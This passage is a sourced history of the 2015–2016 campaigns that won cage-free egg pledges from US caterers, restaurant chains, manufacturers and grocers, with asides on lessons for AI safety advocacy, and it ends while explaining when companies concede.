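# The cage-free egg pledges of 2015–2016: winning companies one at a time, and what AI safety campaigns can learn from it

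## What did advocates want food companies to change, and how had they tried before 2015?

In 2015 and 2016, a handful of American animal welfare groups persuaded most of the country's large food companies to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The groups took the companies more or less one at a time, and used each pledge to press that company's competitors to do the same. More than 200 companies had pledged by April 2017, according to *Why Are US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* (Bollard, 2017). Lewis Bollard ran the farm animal programme at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker that paid for much of the campaigning from 2016 on, so he knows the history well and also has a stake in it. People who want safety commitments from the companies that build the most capable AI systems face a similar task, because they too must persuade a few large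 competitors, each reluctant to accept a burden that the others avoid.

The pledges came after about ten years of slower work, and some of that work failed.

### How farms house laying hens

A battery cage, or conventional cage, is a small wire cage that typically holds six to ten laying hens, with machinery to bring feed and water and carry the eggs away. About 95% of American eggs came from such cages in the early 2010s. Each hen usually had 67 square inches of floor space, less than three quarters of a sheet of letter paper, according to *Table Egg Production and Hen Welfare* (Greene and Cowan, 2014), a report for the US Congress. Farmers started using cages in the 1950s because cages reduced disease, kept eggs cleaner, and let farms automate and fit more hens into a building.

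An enriched cage is larger than a battery cage and contains a perch, a nest area and somewhere to scratch. European firms developed it in the 1980s in response to criticism of battery cages, and since 2012 it has been the only kind of cage that European Union law allows for laying hens. Advocates do not count it as cage-free. In cage-free housing, hens move about a barn, usually on litter, and lay in nest boxes. An aviary is a cage-free barn with several levels. Cage-free hens need not have outdoor access.

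Leaving the cage mostly gives hens more freedom to behave naturally. According to Greene and Cowan's summary of a review of 202 research articles, battery cages stop hens from doing things they are strongly driven to do, such as nesting and stretching their wings, for their whole laying lives. Enriched cages allow some of this behaviour but leave little room to run or flap, while cage-free barns have space for the full range of movement. Bollard (2016) reports in *Initial Grants to Support Corporate Cage-free Reforms* that Dutch researchers who scored housing from 0 to 10 gave battery cages 0, enriched cages 2.3 and every cage-free system at least 5.8. In *Welfare of laying hens on farm* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023), the European Food Safety Authority's animal welfare panel advised against using cages at all.

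The evidence on health is less clear. A common worry is that more hens die outside cages. *Laying hen mortality in different indoor housing systems* (Schuck-Paim, Negro-Calduch and Alonso, 2021) pooled deaths up to 60 weeks of age in 6,040 commercial flocks from 16 countries. From 2000 on, mortality fell by roughly 0.35 to 0.65 percentage points a year in cage-free aviaries, most likely because farmers were learning to run an unfamiliar kind of barn. It stayed flat in battery cages, and in the most recent data the systems did not differ. But the recent comparison rests on only five data sources per system, and workers may overlook dead birds in a large open building. In Norway, where nearly all eggs come from cage-free farms, mortality in 2019 was still higher in aviaries (3.44%) than in enriched cages (1.96%), according to *Flock Factors Correlated with Elevated Mortality in Non-Beak Trimmed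 Aviary-Housed Layers*. Both figures are low by international standards.

Broken bones seem harder to fix. Hens often fracture the keel, the ridge of the breastbone, and *Keel bone fractures in Danish laying hens* (Thøfner, Dahl and Christensen, 2021) cites rates above 80% in some housing systems. Whether barns make this worse depends partly on whether one counts old or recent fractures. In one study tabulated in *Keel Bone Damage in Commercial Laying Hen Hybrids*, 69% of barn hens had old fractures, compared with 18% of hens in battery cages, but only about 1% of barn hens had recent ones, compared with 25% of the caged hens. Hens in large flocks also injure one another by pecking. Many farms trim beaks to limit the damage, but trimming also harms the birds.

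Some animal activists have used findings like these against the cage-free campaigns. Direct Action Everywhere cited an industry-funded trial in which cage-free hens died more often and breathed worse air. Bollard replied that the trial had put those hens at a disadvantage, because they had spent part of their youth in cages, their operator had experience only with cages, and they belonged to a breed that cage-free farms seldom use. His reply is good on mortality, given what Schuck-Paim and colleagues found about experience, but weaker on air quality, where he relies on a Dutch ranking that puts it far down the list of what matters to hens. Overall, the evidence supports calling cage-free barns a real improvement on both kinds of cage, chiefly in freedom of movement, but not a high standard of welfare.

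### Why go to the buyers?

Farmers own the hens. In 2011 American farms produced 79 billion eggs for eating from about 282 million birds, more than 98% of which lived in flocks of 30,000 or larger. A farm that buys cages expects to use them for 25 to 30 years, and a study for the egg industry, cited by Greene and Cowan, estimated that cage-free eggs cost 25% more than eggs from battery cages. So even a farmer who dislikes cages will probably lose money by converting without a customer lined up.

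The customers that matter are restaurant chains, caterers, food manufacturers and grocers, and the largest buy so many eggs that one company's policy can affect a large number of hens. Aramark, a catering company, expected to buy 230 million eggs in 2015, according to Shanker's *How the Humane Society convinced nearly 100 food companies* (2015). The average American was expected to eat about 258, so one policy at Aramark covered as many eggs as about 890,000 people eat, or the output of roughly 800,000 hens. Grocery retail had also become more concentrated, with the four largest American food retailers raising their share of the market from 13% to 33% after 1990, according to Open Philanthropy's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025). About 30% of eggs reach people in liquid, frozen or dried form, mostly through caterers and manufacturers. Persuading shoppers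 would have done little about those eggs, because shoppers don't choose them.

Food companies can change how farms keep hens by refusing to buy eggs that don't meet their standards. In 2000, partly in response to campaigning, McDonald's, Burger King and other chains began requiring suppliers to give each hen 67 to 72 square inches, up from 48, as Bollard recounts in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Lewis Bollard, February 23, 2017* (2017). Two years later, the egg industry's own certification scheme set its minimum at 67 square inches. The chains may not deserve all the credit for this, because the scheme's scientific advisers had been at work since 1999.

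Purchasing policies had another advantage over state laws. A law that binds farms in one state may only move the hens to another, whereas a company's policy covers all the eggs it buys, wherever the hens live. In the words of Josh Balk, who negotiated with companies for the Humane Society of the United States, "there's no geographic displacement of cruelty." The main constraint was supply. About 5% of eggs came from cage-free or free-range farms, so no large buyer could switch immediately, which is why pledges usually set deadlines years away.

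### The groups and how they worked

The Humane Society of the United States (HSUS) was the largest animal protection organisation in the country, with a reported 11 million members. It did little for farm animals until Wayne Pacelle became its president in 2004 and, the following year, brought in Balk and Paul Shapiro, two activists from a small group called Compassion Over Killing. Mercy for Animals, which Nathan Runkle founded in 1999, spent its first decade or so mainly on undercover investigations. The Humane League was younger and worked with student activists. A British dairy farmer founded Compassion in World Farming in 1967 to lobby for farm animal laws in Britain and then Europe, and it later opened an American branch.

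Bollard estimates that before Open Philanthropy's first grants, all the groups together spent less than $1 million a year on campaigns against battery cages and had fewer than seven people working on them full time.

HSUS liked to begin cooperatively. Balk often opened with what he called a "polite email" to the chief executive, then brought statistics, photographs and video to meetings, without making accusations. He accepted that a company could not do anything that would hurt its business, and HSUS thanked companies for small steps in the hope of larger ones. When the drive-in chain Sonic set a goal in 2011 of buying 5% of its eggs cage-free by 2015, HSUS thanked it at a shareholder meeting. Confrontational campaigns aim to make refusal unpleasant. Groups publish footage from a company's suppliers, picket its restaurants, flood its Facebook page or buy advertisements near its head office.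 Groups used both approaches, keeping confrontation for companies that had turned down a cooperative request. Shanker's portrait of friendly negotiation comes from Balk and from companies that had already agreed, and both had reasons to play down any pressure.

### Investigations, campuses and five per cent pledges

Advocates had been sending undercover investigators into egg farms since about 2000, but the investigation with the largest effect was at a cattle slaughterhouse. In 2008 HSUS released footage of workers at Hallmark/Westland in California dragging sick cows with chains and lifting them with forklifts. The company recalled 143 million pounds of beef, then the largest meat recall in American history, and went out of business. Food executives could see that one video might ruin a supplier and so hurt the companies that bought from it.

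From about 2004 to 2009, HSUS and other organisations also helped students press their universities to buy cage-free eggs, starting with well-known ones such as Stanford. Each campus bought few eggs, but these campaigns trained people who later ran the corporate campaigns, and they put early pressure on caterers such as Aramark, which run university dining halls.

HSUS launched "No Battery Eggs", its campaign aimed at food companies, in January 2005. A few firms with a reputation for social responsibility, including Whole Foods and Unilever, agreed to go entirely cage-free. Fast food and restaurant chains such as Burger King and IHOP promised only that 2 to 5% of their eggs would be cage-free. At the time, companies could argue with some justification that there weren't enough cage-free eggs for them to do more. These pledges helped few hens directly, but they gave egg producers a reason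 to build some cage-free barns, which made it harder for companies to cite a lack of supply later.

In April 2012 Burger King went much further and promised to use only cage-free eggs by 2017. Shanker records that in August that year the caterer Sodexo promised to buy only cage-free shell eggs by July 2014, though this left out liquid eggs. Bollard's claim that no other major food company pledged to go cage-free in the two years after Burger King's promise is therefore slightly too strong. Still, there was no run of pledges like the one that came later, in large part because HSUS had by then committed itself to a different plan.

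### The ballot box and the deal with the egg industry

HSUS had been winning ballot measures. In about half the American states, citizens who gather enough signatures can put a law to the voters, which gets around legislatures where farm lobbies are strong. Voters in Florida in 2002 and Arizona in 2006 banned gestation crates, the narrow stalls that confine pregnant pigs. In November 2008, California passed Proposition 2 with more than 63% of the vote, after each side had spent around $10 million. The law required farms in the state, from January 1, 2015, to give laying hens, calves and pregnant pigs enough room to lie down, stand up, turn around and fully extend their limbs.

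The measure allowed farms in other states to keep their cages and undercut Californian farms, as Time noted in its report on the vote. The legislature closed this gap in 2010. According to the California Legislature's *Bill Text*, the law bans the sale of shell eggs in the state from 2015 on if the hens lived on a farm that fails the Proposition 2 standard. Missouri, which sent about a third of its eggs to California, sued over the law in February 2014 and estimated that compliance would cost its farmers $120 million.

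The California laws did not require cage-free housing, though HSUS had hoped they would. Proposition 2 described the movements hens had to be able to make but gave no measurements. State egg rules approved in 2013 required 116 square inches per hen in groups of nine or more, which a large enough cage can provide. But the laws set a 2015 deadline that forced farmers to rethink their buildings, because the California market was too big for many of them to give up.

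In other states, the threat of a vote was enough to win concessions. To head off an HSUS ballot measure, Michigan's farm industry negotiated a law in 2009 that would phase out battery cages by 2019, and Ohio's agreed in 2010 to a moratorium on new battery cage buildings. But this strategy could not be used in Iowa, Pennsylvania and Indiana, which together had about 99 million of the country's 282 million laying hens, because those states do not let citizens propose laws by ballot.

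In March 2011 an executive of United Egg Producers (UEP), whose members kept at least 90% of American laying hens, met Pacelle after hearing that HSUS might accept enriched cages. By July the longtime opponents had agreed to ask Congress together for a national law. It would require egg producers to replace every battery cage with an enriched cage by the end of 2029, give each hen nearly double the usual space, and print the type of housing on every carton. In return, HSUS would start no more ballot measures, lawsuits or investigations against UEP's members, and would not pay anyone else to undermine the agreement. The deal immediately suspended a ballot measure in Washington State, where activists were about to hand in more than 350,000 signatures, according to KNKX's *Deal suspends chicken cage ballot measures*.

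UEP wanted one national rule in place of a patchwork of state ones, and its president said the industry could not win ballot fights even with millions to spend. A federal law would extend HSUS's reach to Iowa, but to support it HSUS had to give up its principle that hens should not live in cages. Some animal groups refused to do the same. The Humane Farming Association campaigned against what it called the "Rotten Egg Bill", arguing that hens would stay in cages for good.

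The decisive opposition came from beef and pork producers, who feared that a federal standard for hens would become a precedent for cattle and pigs, and lobbied hard against it. The House version had 153 cosponsors in 2012 but did not pass. Supporters also tried and failed to attach the measure to the large farm bill Congress was writing. UEP gave up when that bill became law without the measure in February 2014, as Agri-Pulse's *Egg producers, Humane Society end joint effort on egg bill* (2014) reported, and the two sides let their agreement lapse.

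Because of the failed deal, HSUS had lost more than two years in which it could have pressured the egg industry. The deal also left cage-free housing with an awkward rival, because UEP kept describing enriched cages as the industry's future. But the main body of egg farmers had publicly accepted that the battery cage should go, and HSUS was free to campaign again.

### Practice on pigs

While the deal lasted, the HSUS staff who dealt with companies had turned to gestation crates. In 2012 McDonald's pledged to phase out pork from farms that use them. The investor Carl Icahn had added to the pressure by telling its chief executive that he would buy enough shares to get onto the board if the company didn't act. More than 60 large food companies eventually made such pledges, and Bollard calls the McDonald's pledge a major catalyst for the rest. The campaign also gave HSUS working relationships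 with the people who set purchasing policy at many of the companies it would soon ask about eggs. In the 2017 conversation, however, Bollard's impression was that pork producers had done little in response to the pledges, possibly because they expected the buyers not to follow through.

The groups spent several months of 2014 finishing their work on crates. Late that year, with the California laws about to take effect, they returned to working on battery cages.

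## How did the pledges spread through American food companies in 2015 and 2016?

When advocates resumed campaigning against battery cages in late 2014, they worked through the food industry one sector at a time. According to Bollard, they began with caterers, then moved to fast food chains, food manufacturers and finally grocers. Companies made their pledges in roughly that order between February 2015 and April 2016, although some pledged well before the rest of their sector.

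### The caterers

Compass Group, Aramark and Sodexo, the three largest caterers in the country, together bought about a billion eggs a year. By early 2015 they had largely switched to cage-free shell eggs. Compass had adopted a cage-free policy for shell eggs in 2007, and Aramark already bought nearly all of its shell eggs from cage-free farms. The advocacy groups now wanted the caterers to switch their liquid eggs too.

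Sodexo pledged first, on February 19, 2015, with a deadline of the end of 2020. The Humane League had been campaigning publicly against the company for a few weeks. Sodexo bought about 20 million pounds of liquid eggs a year from 750,000 hens, according to FoodService Director's *Sodexo expands its animal welfare policy* (2015). The Humane League then campaigned against Aramark, which pledged on March 12, also with a 2020 deadline. That campaign lasted ten days, and the pledge covered 770,000 hens, The Humane League (2015) told its supporters.

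The group relied on months of private talks with Compass, according to Sustainable Brands' *Humane League Campaigns Prompt Sweeping Improvements to Animal Welfare in Food Industry*. On March 16, four days after Aramark's pledge, Compass promised to switch to cage-free liquid eggs by the end of 2019. The switch would cover 30 million pounds of eggs a year and affect more than a million hens, according to Compass Group (2015).

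It's hard to say how much the public campaigns added. Aramark's *Statement on Cage-Free Egg Commitment & Timing* (2015) presents the pledge as a joint project with HSUS, quotes Josh Balk, and doesn't mention The Humane League. Aramark had also spent several years helping hundreds of its clients buy cage-free liquid eggs. So the ten days of pressure probably sped up a decision the company was already approaching. HSUS negotiated while The Humane League campaigned, and each group could truthfully claim some credit.

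The three pledges covered about 2.5 million hens, or roughly 1% of the national flock.

### The summer campaign against Costco

Costco, a chain of warehouse stores, was the first large grocer to face a major campaign. In June 2015 HSUS released undercover video from Hillandale Farms, one of the country's largest egg producers, and said that Costco sold eggs from hens kept in the conditions it showed. The actor Ryan Gosling wrote an open letter to Costco's chief executive, Craig Jelinek (Wang and Hawkins 2015, *Ryan Gosling Slams Costco Over Undercover Egg Farm Video*, ABC News), and Brad Pitt wrote one too.

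In July Jelinek complained that the campaign was unfair to Costco and would not name a date for the change, although the company had pledged in 2007 to go fully cage-free, according to Consumerist. On December 2 Costco said in a statement that it was "committed to going cage-free". Cage-free eggs had risen from 2% of the eggs it sold in 2006 to 26%, and it expected to sell more than a billion of them in 2016.

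Bollard cites this reversal as evidence that campaigning worked, and the timing supports him. But Costco conceded less than the headlines suggested. Fox Business' *How 2015 Became the Year of the Cage-Free Hen* (2015) reported that the company planned to go cage-free in 2016. Costco's statement, which the fact-checking site Snopes reproduces, restated an eight-year-old goal and described the company's progress, but gave no deadline. It also came three months after McDonald's had pledged, so the summer's campaign was not the only pressure on Costco.

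### McDonald's

On September 9, 2015, McDonald's announced that its nearly 16,000 restaurants in the United States and Canada would use only cage-free eggs within ten years. The company bought about 2 billion eggs a year in the United States, a little over 4% of national production, and another 120 million in Canada. Only 13 million of its American eggs, less than 1%, were cage-free. HSUS estimated that the pledge would affect about 8 million hens, while Compassion in World Farming's *Big Announcement from McDonald's* (2015) put the number at over 7 million.

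Advocates had been lobbying McDonald's about hens since long before 2015. Henry Spira, an activist best known for his campaigns against animal testing, raised the treatment of hens with the company's executives in 1989, according to *Breaking Free of Misery* (MacAlpine, 2009), an article in HSUS's own magazine. HSUS started trying to negotiate in about 2005. In 2009, as a shareholder, it proposed that McDonald's phase in cage-free eggs in the United States. The proposal won at least 5% of the vote, enough for HSUS to put it to shareholders again the next year. By then the company's British restaurants were already using only cage-free eggs. Paul Shapiro, who lobbied McDonald's for HSUS, said the company always told him that the market could not supply nearly enough cage-free eggs.

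Investigators had also embarrassed McDonald's. In November 2011 ABC News received footage that Mercy for Animals had filmed at Sparboe Farms, a McDonald's supplier that produced more than 3 billion eggs a year. McDonald's dropped Sparboe, as MPR News' *McDonald's drops Minn. egg supplier over cruelty charges* (2011) reported, but kept buying eggs from caged hens. In 2013 Mercy for Animals released more footage, from two Alberta farms that supplied McDonald's in Canada. Nearly 75,000 Americans and 120,000 Canadians signed petitions, according to Mercy For Animals (2015). This pressure made cages a known problem inside the company, but it does not explain why McDonald's waited until 2015 to act.

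*Inside McDonald's Bold Decision to Go Cage-Free* (Kowitt, 2016) is the fullest account of the decision, and draws on interviews with the company's executives and one of its main egg farmers. McDonald's had helped to found the industry coalition whose trial Direct Action Everywhere later used against the cage-free campaigns. The trial found that mortality was higher in the cage-free barn and that hens in enriched cages laid the most eggs. Hugues Labrecque, who ran the business at Cargill that supplied McDonald's with eggs, told Kowitt that "science was telling us enriched". But the trial had not covered what customers thought, and customers did not know what an enriched cage was, so McDonald's would have had to help pay for new housing without getting any credit for it.

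McDonald's also had a new chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, who took over in March 2015. He had run the British business from 2006, so he knew that the company could sell breakfast without eggs from caged hens. British advocates contacted him after his promotion, and Bollard thinks this contributed to the pledge. But the plan predated his appointment, and Mike Andres, the president of the American business, had been pushing for it. Easterbrook seems mainly to have sped it up. McDonald's had previously avoided talking about a change until it was complete, because it feared a backlash, but Easterbrook was willing to announce a goal that the company would take ten years to reach. The public promise to buy 2 billion cage-free eggs a year also addressed the old objection about supply, because it gave farmers a reason to produce them.

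Easterbrook had commercial reasons to hurry. Revenue and profits were falling when he arrived, and younger customers were turning away from processed food. Three days into his tenure, McDonald's announced it would stop buying chicken raised with antibiotics important to human medicine. About a week before the egg pledge, it said it would serve breakfast all day from October, so it would need even more eggs and its recovery would depend more on them.

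An outbreak of bird flu that year had killed 11% of the country's laying hens. The egg shortage was a reason to wait, but the outbreak also gave farmers a chance to refit their empty barns before buying new birds, as Strom (2015) pointed out in the New York Times article *McDonald’s Plans a Shift to Eggs From Only Cage-Free Hens*. Strom describes the timing as possibly fortunate but doesn't report that McDonald's chose it for this reason.

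The ten-year deadline reflects how slowly farms can change. Herbruck's Poultry Ranch in Michigan, which sent McDonald's a third of the eggs from its 8.5 million hens, expected to remodel 26 buildings and rebuild another five. It had promised its existing cage-free eggs to other customers and did not expect to deliver any to McDonald's until 2017. Herbruck's had stopped building cages in 2005, and Michigan's 2009 law would have required it to change its remaining barns anyway.

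In Animal Wellness Action's *The Cage Age in American Agriculture Must Face Its Sunset*, Pacelle later described the McDonald's pledge as a deal that he, Balk and Shapiro had helped to negotiate. The company's announcement (McDonald's, 2015) attributes it to customers' changing expectations and names no advocacy group. Both accounts are probably true but incomplete. Advocates had kept raising the request with the company for 26 years and had taught some of its customers to dislike cages, and in 2015 they found managers who needed good news about the food.

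### Restaurants and manufacturers

Other companies followed quickly. *The Food Industry's Cage-Free Future*, a compilation of company statements up to March 24, 2016, lists about half a dozen pledges from 2015 that came before McDonald's, about 20 from the rest of that year, and more than 40 from the first twelve weeks of 2016, leaving out egg producers. The list covers only some of the larger companies and includes some restatements of older promises, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but the acceleration is too large to be explained by these flaws.

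Dunkin' Donuts had been in friendly talks with HSUS since 2012. In March 2015 it promised to raise the cage-free share of its American eggs from 5% to 10% by 2016, and to study whether it could ever reach 100%, as Shanker reported. On December 7, 2015, it promised to reach 100% by 2025.

Starbucks set a goal of going cage-free by 2020 on October 1, and the bakery chain Panera, which used about 120 million eggs a year, did the same on November 5. Taco Bell promised on November 16 that its more than 6,000 American restaurants would be cage-free by the end of 2016. It could move so fast partly because it used about 130 million eggs a year by HSUS's estimate, far fewer than McDonald's. Bollard understands that Taco Bell and Dunkin' made their announcements jointly with advocates after negotiation. Subway, which had 30,000 North American locations, set a 2025 deadline on December 28.

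Companies that had not pledged began to stand out. On December 21 Fox Business named Wendy's, Denny's and IHOP among the chains that were falling behind, and quoted a Mercy for Animals campaigner saying Wendy's would soon be at a competitive disadvantage. A week later the same campaigner directed readers of *Costco Commits to Going Cage-Free After Months of Pressure* (Bhumitra, 2015) to a petition against Wendy's. Wendy's pledged on January 4, 2016, with a 2020 deadline. Denny's pledged ten days later with a 2026 deadline, and IHOP's owner pledged on February 18 with a 2025 deadline.

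Burger King had promised in 2012 to go cage-free by 2017. On February 1, 2016, its parent company, Restaurant Brands International, committed to cage-free eggs worldwide but set 2025 as the date for Burger King in the United States, Canada and Mexico. The compilation lists this as a pledge, although it delayed the change for American hens by eight years.

Among manufacturers, General Mills acted before McDonald's, announcing in July 2015 that it would switch to cage-free eggs, according to CNNMoney's *Cage-free eggs cracked these corporate shells*. Kellogg followed on October 29, and both companies set a 2025 deadline. Nestlé, the world's largest food company, pledged on December 22 to switch its American products by 2020. Fortune (2015) reported that it used about 20 million pounds of eggs a year, or some 200 million eggs, none of them cage-free. By then, HSUS, Mercy for Animals and World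 Animal Protection had all been lobbying food companies. Mondelez, Campbell Soup and ConAgra pledged within four days of one another in January 2016, followed by Mars in February and Kraft Heinz on March 1.

Large egg producers were also moving away from cages, and one had started before any of these buyers. Rose Acre Farms, the country's second largest producer with roughly 25 million hens, had decided in about the autumn of 2013 that every barn it built or refurbished would be cage-free. Rembrandt Foods, the third largest, said in October 2015 that cage-free production would become its standard. These decisions mattered most for the supermarkets, which had not yet pledged.

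### The supermarkets hold out

At the end of 2015, HSUS helped public radio compile a list of the year's main pledges. Costco was the only grocer on it. Matthew Prescott, HSUS's food policy director, called grocers "the final frontier on this issue" (WGBH, 2015).

Supermarkets had made smaller concessions before. In 2007 Safeway refused to talk to HSUS until the group filed a shareholder resolution, then called within two days to negotiate and agreed to double the share of cage-free eggs it offered. It could do this and still sell ordinary eggs to shoppers who didn't want cage-free ones. At Kroger, the largest supermarket chain, 15% of eggs were cage-free in 2015. Walmart went a little further in May of that year. It asked suppliers to find solutions to problems such as battery cages and said it would prefer suppliers with cage-free housing, but it set no date to stop buying caged eggs.

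That winter, it became harder for grocers to argue that farmers would never produce enough cage-free eggs, because the largest producers were planning to. The groups also had more money. On January 20, 2016, Target, which also sells groceries, promised to sell only cage-free shell eggs by 2025. Bollard's timeline does not mention a campaign against the company.

### The Open Philanthropy grants

Open Philanthropy recommended three grants in late December 2015, totaling $2.5 million over two years. Brulliard (2016) reported in *How eggs became a victory for the animal welfare movement* that The Humane League and Mercy for Animals received $1 million each and HSUS received $500,000. The official award date, at least for HSUS, was February 2016, according to Open Philanthropy's *Humane Society of the United States — Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns* (2016). About $1.5 million of the money was for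 the first year, which was more than all the groups together had been spending annually on battery cages.

The grants came too late to have caused any of the 2015 pledges. Bollard, who recommended them, names five large companies and writes that only McDonald's had announced its pledge when the decision was being made. That is slightly wrong, because Costco, one of the five, had published its statement on December 2. By late December, Taco Bell, Starbucks, Dunkin', Kellogg, Nestlé and the three caterers had also pledged. By March, Bollard worried that the grants might have been unnecessary.

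He justified the grants partly on cost. The groups had spent about $2.5 million on corporate cage-free campaigns over the previous few years, and by March 2016 he estimated that the resulting pledges would keep 125 million hens out of cages. If the campaigns brought the change forward by five years, that comes to 625 million hen-years outside cages, about 250 per dollar. The figure falls to about 38 if the spending also includes the first year of grants and as much as $12.5 million for Proposition 2 and every undercover egg investigation ever done in the United States. Both figures assume that companies keep their pledges and would otherwise have gone cage-free at least five years later. They also count pledges that the groups won after the decision to fund them, so they are a better measure of the campaigns' results than of what Open Philanthropy knew in December.

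Bollard's best argument that Open Philanthropy's funding made a difference concerns the grocers. Before Open Philanthropy approached Mercy for Animals about funding, the group had worked on cages almost entirely through investigations. With the grant, it launched a large public campaign against Safeway in January 2016.

### The grocers give way

Mercy For Animals' petition, *Safeway* (2016), dates from January 31 and lists five competitors that had already pledged: Ahold, CVS, Target, Costco and BJ's Wholesale Club. BJ's, CVS and Ahold announced their pledges between February 9 and 23, so the group must have added their names during the campaign. It collected more than 65,000 signatures and protested at Safeway's headquarters, and The Humane League campaigned alongside it. On March 1 Safeway's owner, Albertsons, which Mercy For Animals ranked as the country's second largest grocer, set a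 goal of selling only cage-free eggs by 2025, "based on available supply" (Albertsons 2016).

Kroger set the same goal on March 2, a day after The Humane League launched a campaign against it, according to The Daily Meal's *Kroger Supermarket Chain Will Switch to 100 Percent Cage-Free Eggs by 2025*. One day of petitioning can hardly have changed the purchasing policy of a company that size, so Kroger was probably close to a decision already, or wanted to avoid a fight like the one Albertsons had just ended by giving in. Delhaize America, which owned Food Lion, also pledged on March 2, and Aldi followed on March 10. On March 29 Supervalu announced a policy covering 1.5 million hens, which it had developed with Mercy for Animals. Three regional chains, Ingles, Meijer and Stater Bros., pledged in the first days of April, according to the news service FERN.

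Walmart, which sold about a quarter of all groceries in the United States, pledged on April 5. Its supply chain had 35 million hens, according to *Monumental* (Coman-Hidy, 2016). That is more than four times as many as McDonald's, and about one in eight of the country's laying hens. Walmart aimed to be fully cage-free by 2025, subject to "available supply, affordability and customer demand", according to Store Brands. The last two conditions make it easier to back out than the one Albertsons set.

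Bollard includes Walmart among the grocers that pledged after major campaigns. Walmart had seen what happened to Safeway, but the people who dealt with the company describe a quieter process. Pacelle wrote in HuffPost that he and Balk had travelled to its headquarters in Arkansas many times over a decade and had found its staff welcoming. David Coman-Hidy, who led The Humane League, says his group approached Walmart at the start of 2016 with a firm request and then worked out the policy with its sustainability staff.

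The main pledges were these:

| Date | Company | Deadline | Scale | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 19, 2015 | Sodexo (liquid eggs) | End of 2020 | 750,000 hens | Public campaign and negotiation |
| Mar 12, 2015 | Aramark (liquid eggs) | 2020 | 770,000 hens | Public campaign and negotiation |
| Mar 16, 2015 | Compass (liquid eggs) | End of 2019 | Over 1 million hens | Private talks |
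| Sep 9, 2015 | McDonald's | 2025 | 2.1 billion eggs a year; 7–8 million hens | Long private lobbying; earlier investigations and petitions |
| Nov 16, 2015 | Taco Bell | End of 2016 | 130 million eggs a year | Negotiation |
| Dec 2, 2015 | Costco | None | Over 1 billion cage-free eggs expected in 2016 | Public campaign |
| Dec 7, 2015 | Dunkin' Donuts | 2025 | All US eggs | Private talks since 2012 |
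| Dec 22, 2015 | Nestlé (US) | 2020 | 200 million eggs a year | Lobbying by several groups |
| Jan 4, 2016 | Wendy's | 2020 | All US and Canadian restaurants | Public petition |
| Jan 20, 2016 | Target (shell eggs) | 2025 | All US stores | Unclear |
| Mar 1, 2016 | Albertsons and Safeway | 2025 | All stores | Public campaign |
| Mar 2, 2016 | Kroger | 2025 | All stores | Public campaign, one day old |
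| Apr 5, 2016 | Walmart | 2025 | 35 million hens | Private talks |

### The tally in April 2017

The groups spent the rest of 2016 on the companies that had not yet pledged. By April 2017, Bollard counted pledges from more than 200 companies, including all of the 25 largest grocers and 16 of the 20 largest fast food chains. By then, Open Philanthropy's funding for the American campaigns had reached $3 million, and Compassion in World Farming's American branch had become a fourth recipient.

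The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the pledges would affect about 225 million hens, or roughly 70% of the non-organic flock. Before the campaigns, pledges had covered less than 5%. Just before Walmart's announcement, Bollard had estimated 125 million hens, so if the two figures are comparable, Walmart accounts for about a third of the increase between them.

If every company kept its pledge, 225 million hens would live outside cages. In August 2016 about 90% of laying hens were still in cages. By then Chad Gregory, the president of United Egg Producers, accepted that the industry would have to convert, but he told Brulliard that it would not be ready by 2025, when most of the pledges were due.

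## What made a company give in to a campaign?

Costco held out against a public campaign for nearly six months in 2015. Kroger gave in after a day, and many companies pledged before facing any public campaign. The groups used much the same approach each time, but companies gave in at very different points.

### The steps of a campaign

The Humane League started by emailing the leaders of many retailers and restaurant chains, because emails cost almost nothing to send. In July 2014 David Coman-Hidy told Animal Charity Evaluators, which reviews animal charities, that his group would name competitors that had already adopted the policy, point out to each company that it was lagging behind, and ask about its plans. Often nobody replied, and some companies answered that they were already doing something.

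According to Bollard, advocates spent a decade getting to know the decision-makers at large food companies and working out who inside each company already favoured reform. If a company still refused to adopt a policy, or would not meet them, they prepared a campaign. Before launching it, they tried to meet the company and outline what was about to happen. The launch date therefore served as a deadline for the company to pledge before the public heard anything.

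After private talks with Costco failed, HSUS campaigned publicly for the company to set a date for its 2007 promise to go cage-free. It began with the undercover video from Hillandale Farms, which showed live hens caged with the corpses of other hens. Ryan Gosling's letter to the chief executive followed less than two weeks later, as Yagoda (2015) reported. In a July opinion piece for the New York Times, *Free the Hens, Costco*, the comedian Maher (2015) praised the company's wages, health benefits and policy on crates for pigs, but wrote that he could not understand why it refused to set a timeline for hens. This was a clever way to criticise Costco, because the shoppers most likely to care about the hens were probably those who thought of it as a decent company.

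A week later Mercy For Animals and the actor Emily Deschanel reused this publicity in an update to supporters of their petition, with links to the video, Gosling's letter, Maher's article and a news story about Brad Pitt's letter.

Advocates had more expensive tactics in reserve. Bollard lists outdoor advertisements around a company's head office, online advertisements aimed at particular audiences and, for especially stubborn companies, full-page newspaper and television advertisements. Activists protested outside stores and restaurants, and on the campuses that caterers served. Some groups bought shares so they could file shareholder resolutions, then asked large investors to support the resolutions.

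Costco committed in December to going cage-free, but without the date the campaign had asked for. HSUS still counted this as a win. A list that HSUS helped to maintain, published by Fortune (2016) in January, records Costco as committed with "no timeline". HSUS had good reason to settle for this, because the commitment was useful even without a date. By the time the list appeared, Josh Balk was already citing it as a sign that other grocers would soon follow.

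After a company settled, the groups bought advertisements praising its new policies in trade magazines such as Supermarket News and Restaurant News. This rewarded the company and let its competitors know what it had done.

Mercy For Animals took a similar approach with Eggland's Best, the country's largest specialty egg brand. The group released hidden-camera footage of hens packed into filthy cages, some of them sick or injured and without proper veterinary care. After the group had campaigned for weeks, the brand pledged in July 2016 to be cage-free by 2025, a change covering more than 15 million hens, according to Laycock (2016), in *HUGE! Eggland’s Best Announces Cage-Free Egg Policy Following MFA Investigation*. Bollard thinks online video worked especially well when it contradicted the image a company had given its customers, because they felt deceived. This clearly fits Eggland's Best,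 which sells its eggs as better than ordinary ones.

### A rule for when companies concede

Tyler Johnston, who worked on corporate campaigns at The Humane League before turning to AI safety, came to think that most companies made a fairly simple calculation. His rule of thumb was that a company gives in when the expected cost of withstanding the campaign is at least as large as the cost of giving in.

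W is everything the company expects to lose by refusing. Some customers may go elsewhere. Bad publicity may make it harder to keep employees and business partners happy, or may attract regulators. Executives and public relations staff also have to spend time answering letters, calls and reporters. These losses are uncertain, so the company has to weight each one by how likely it is.

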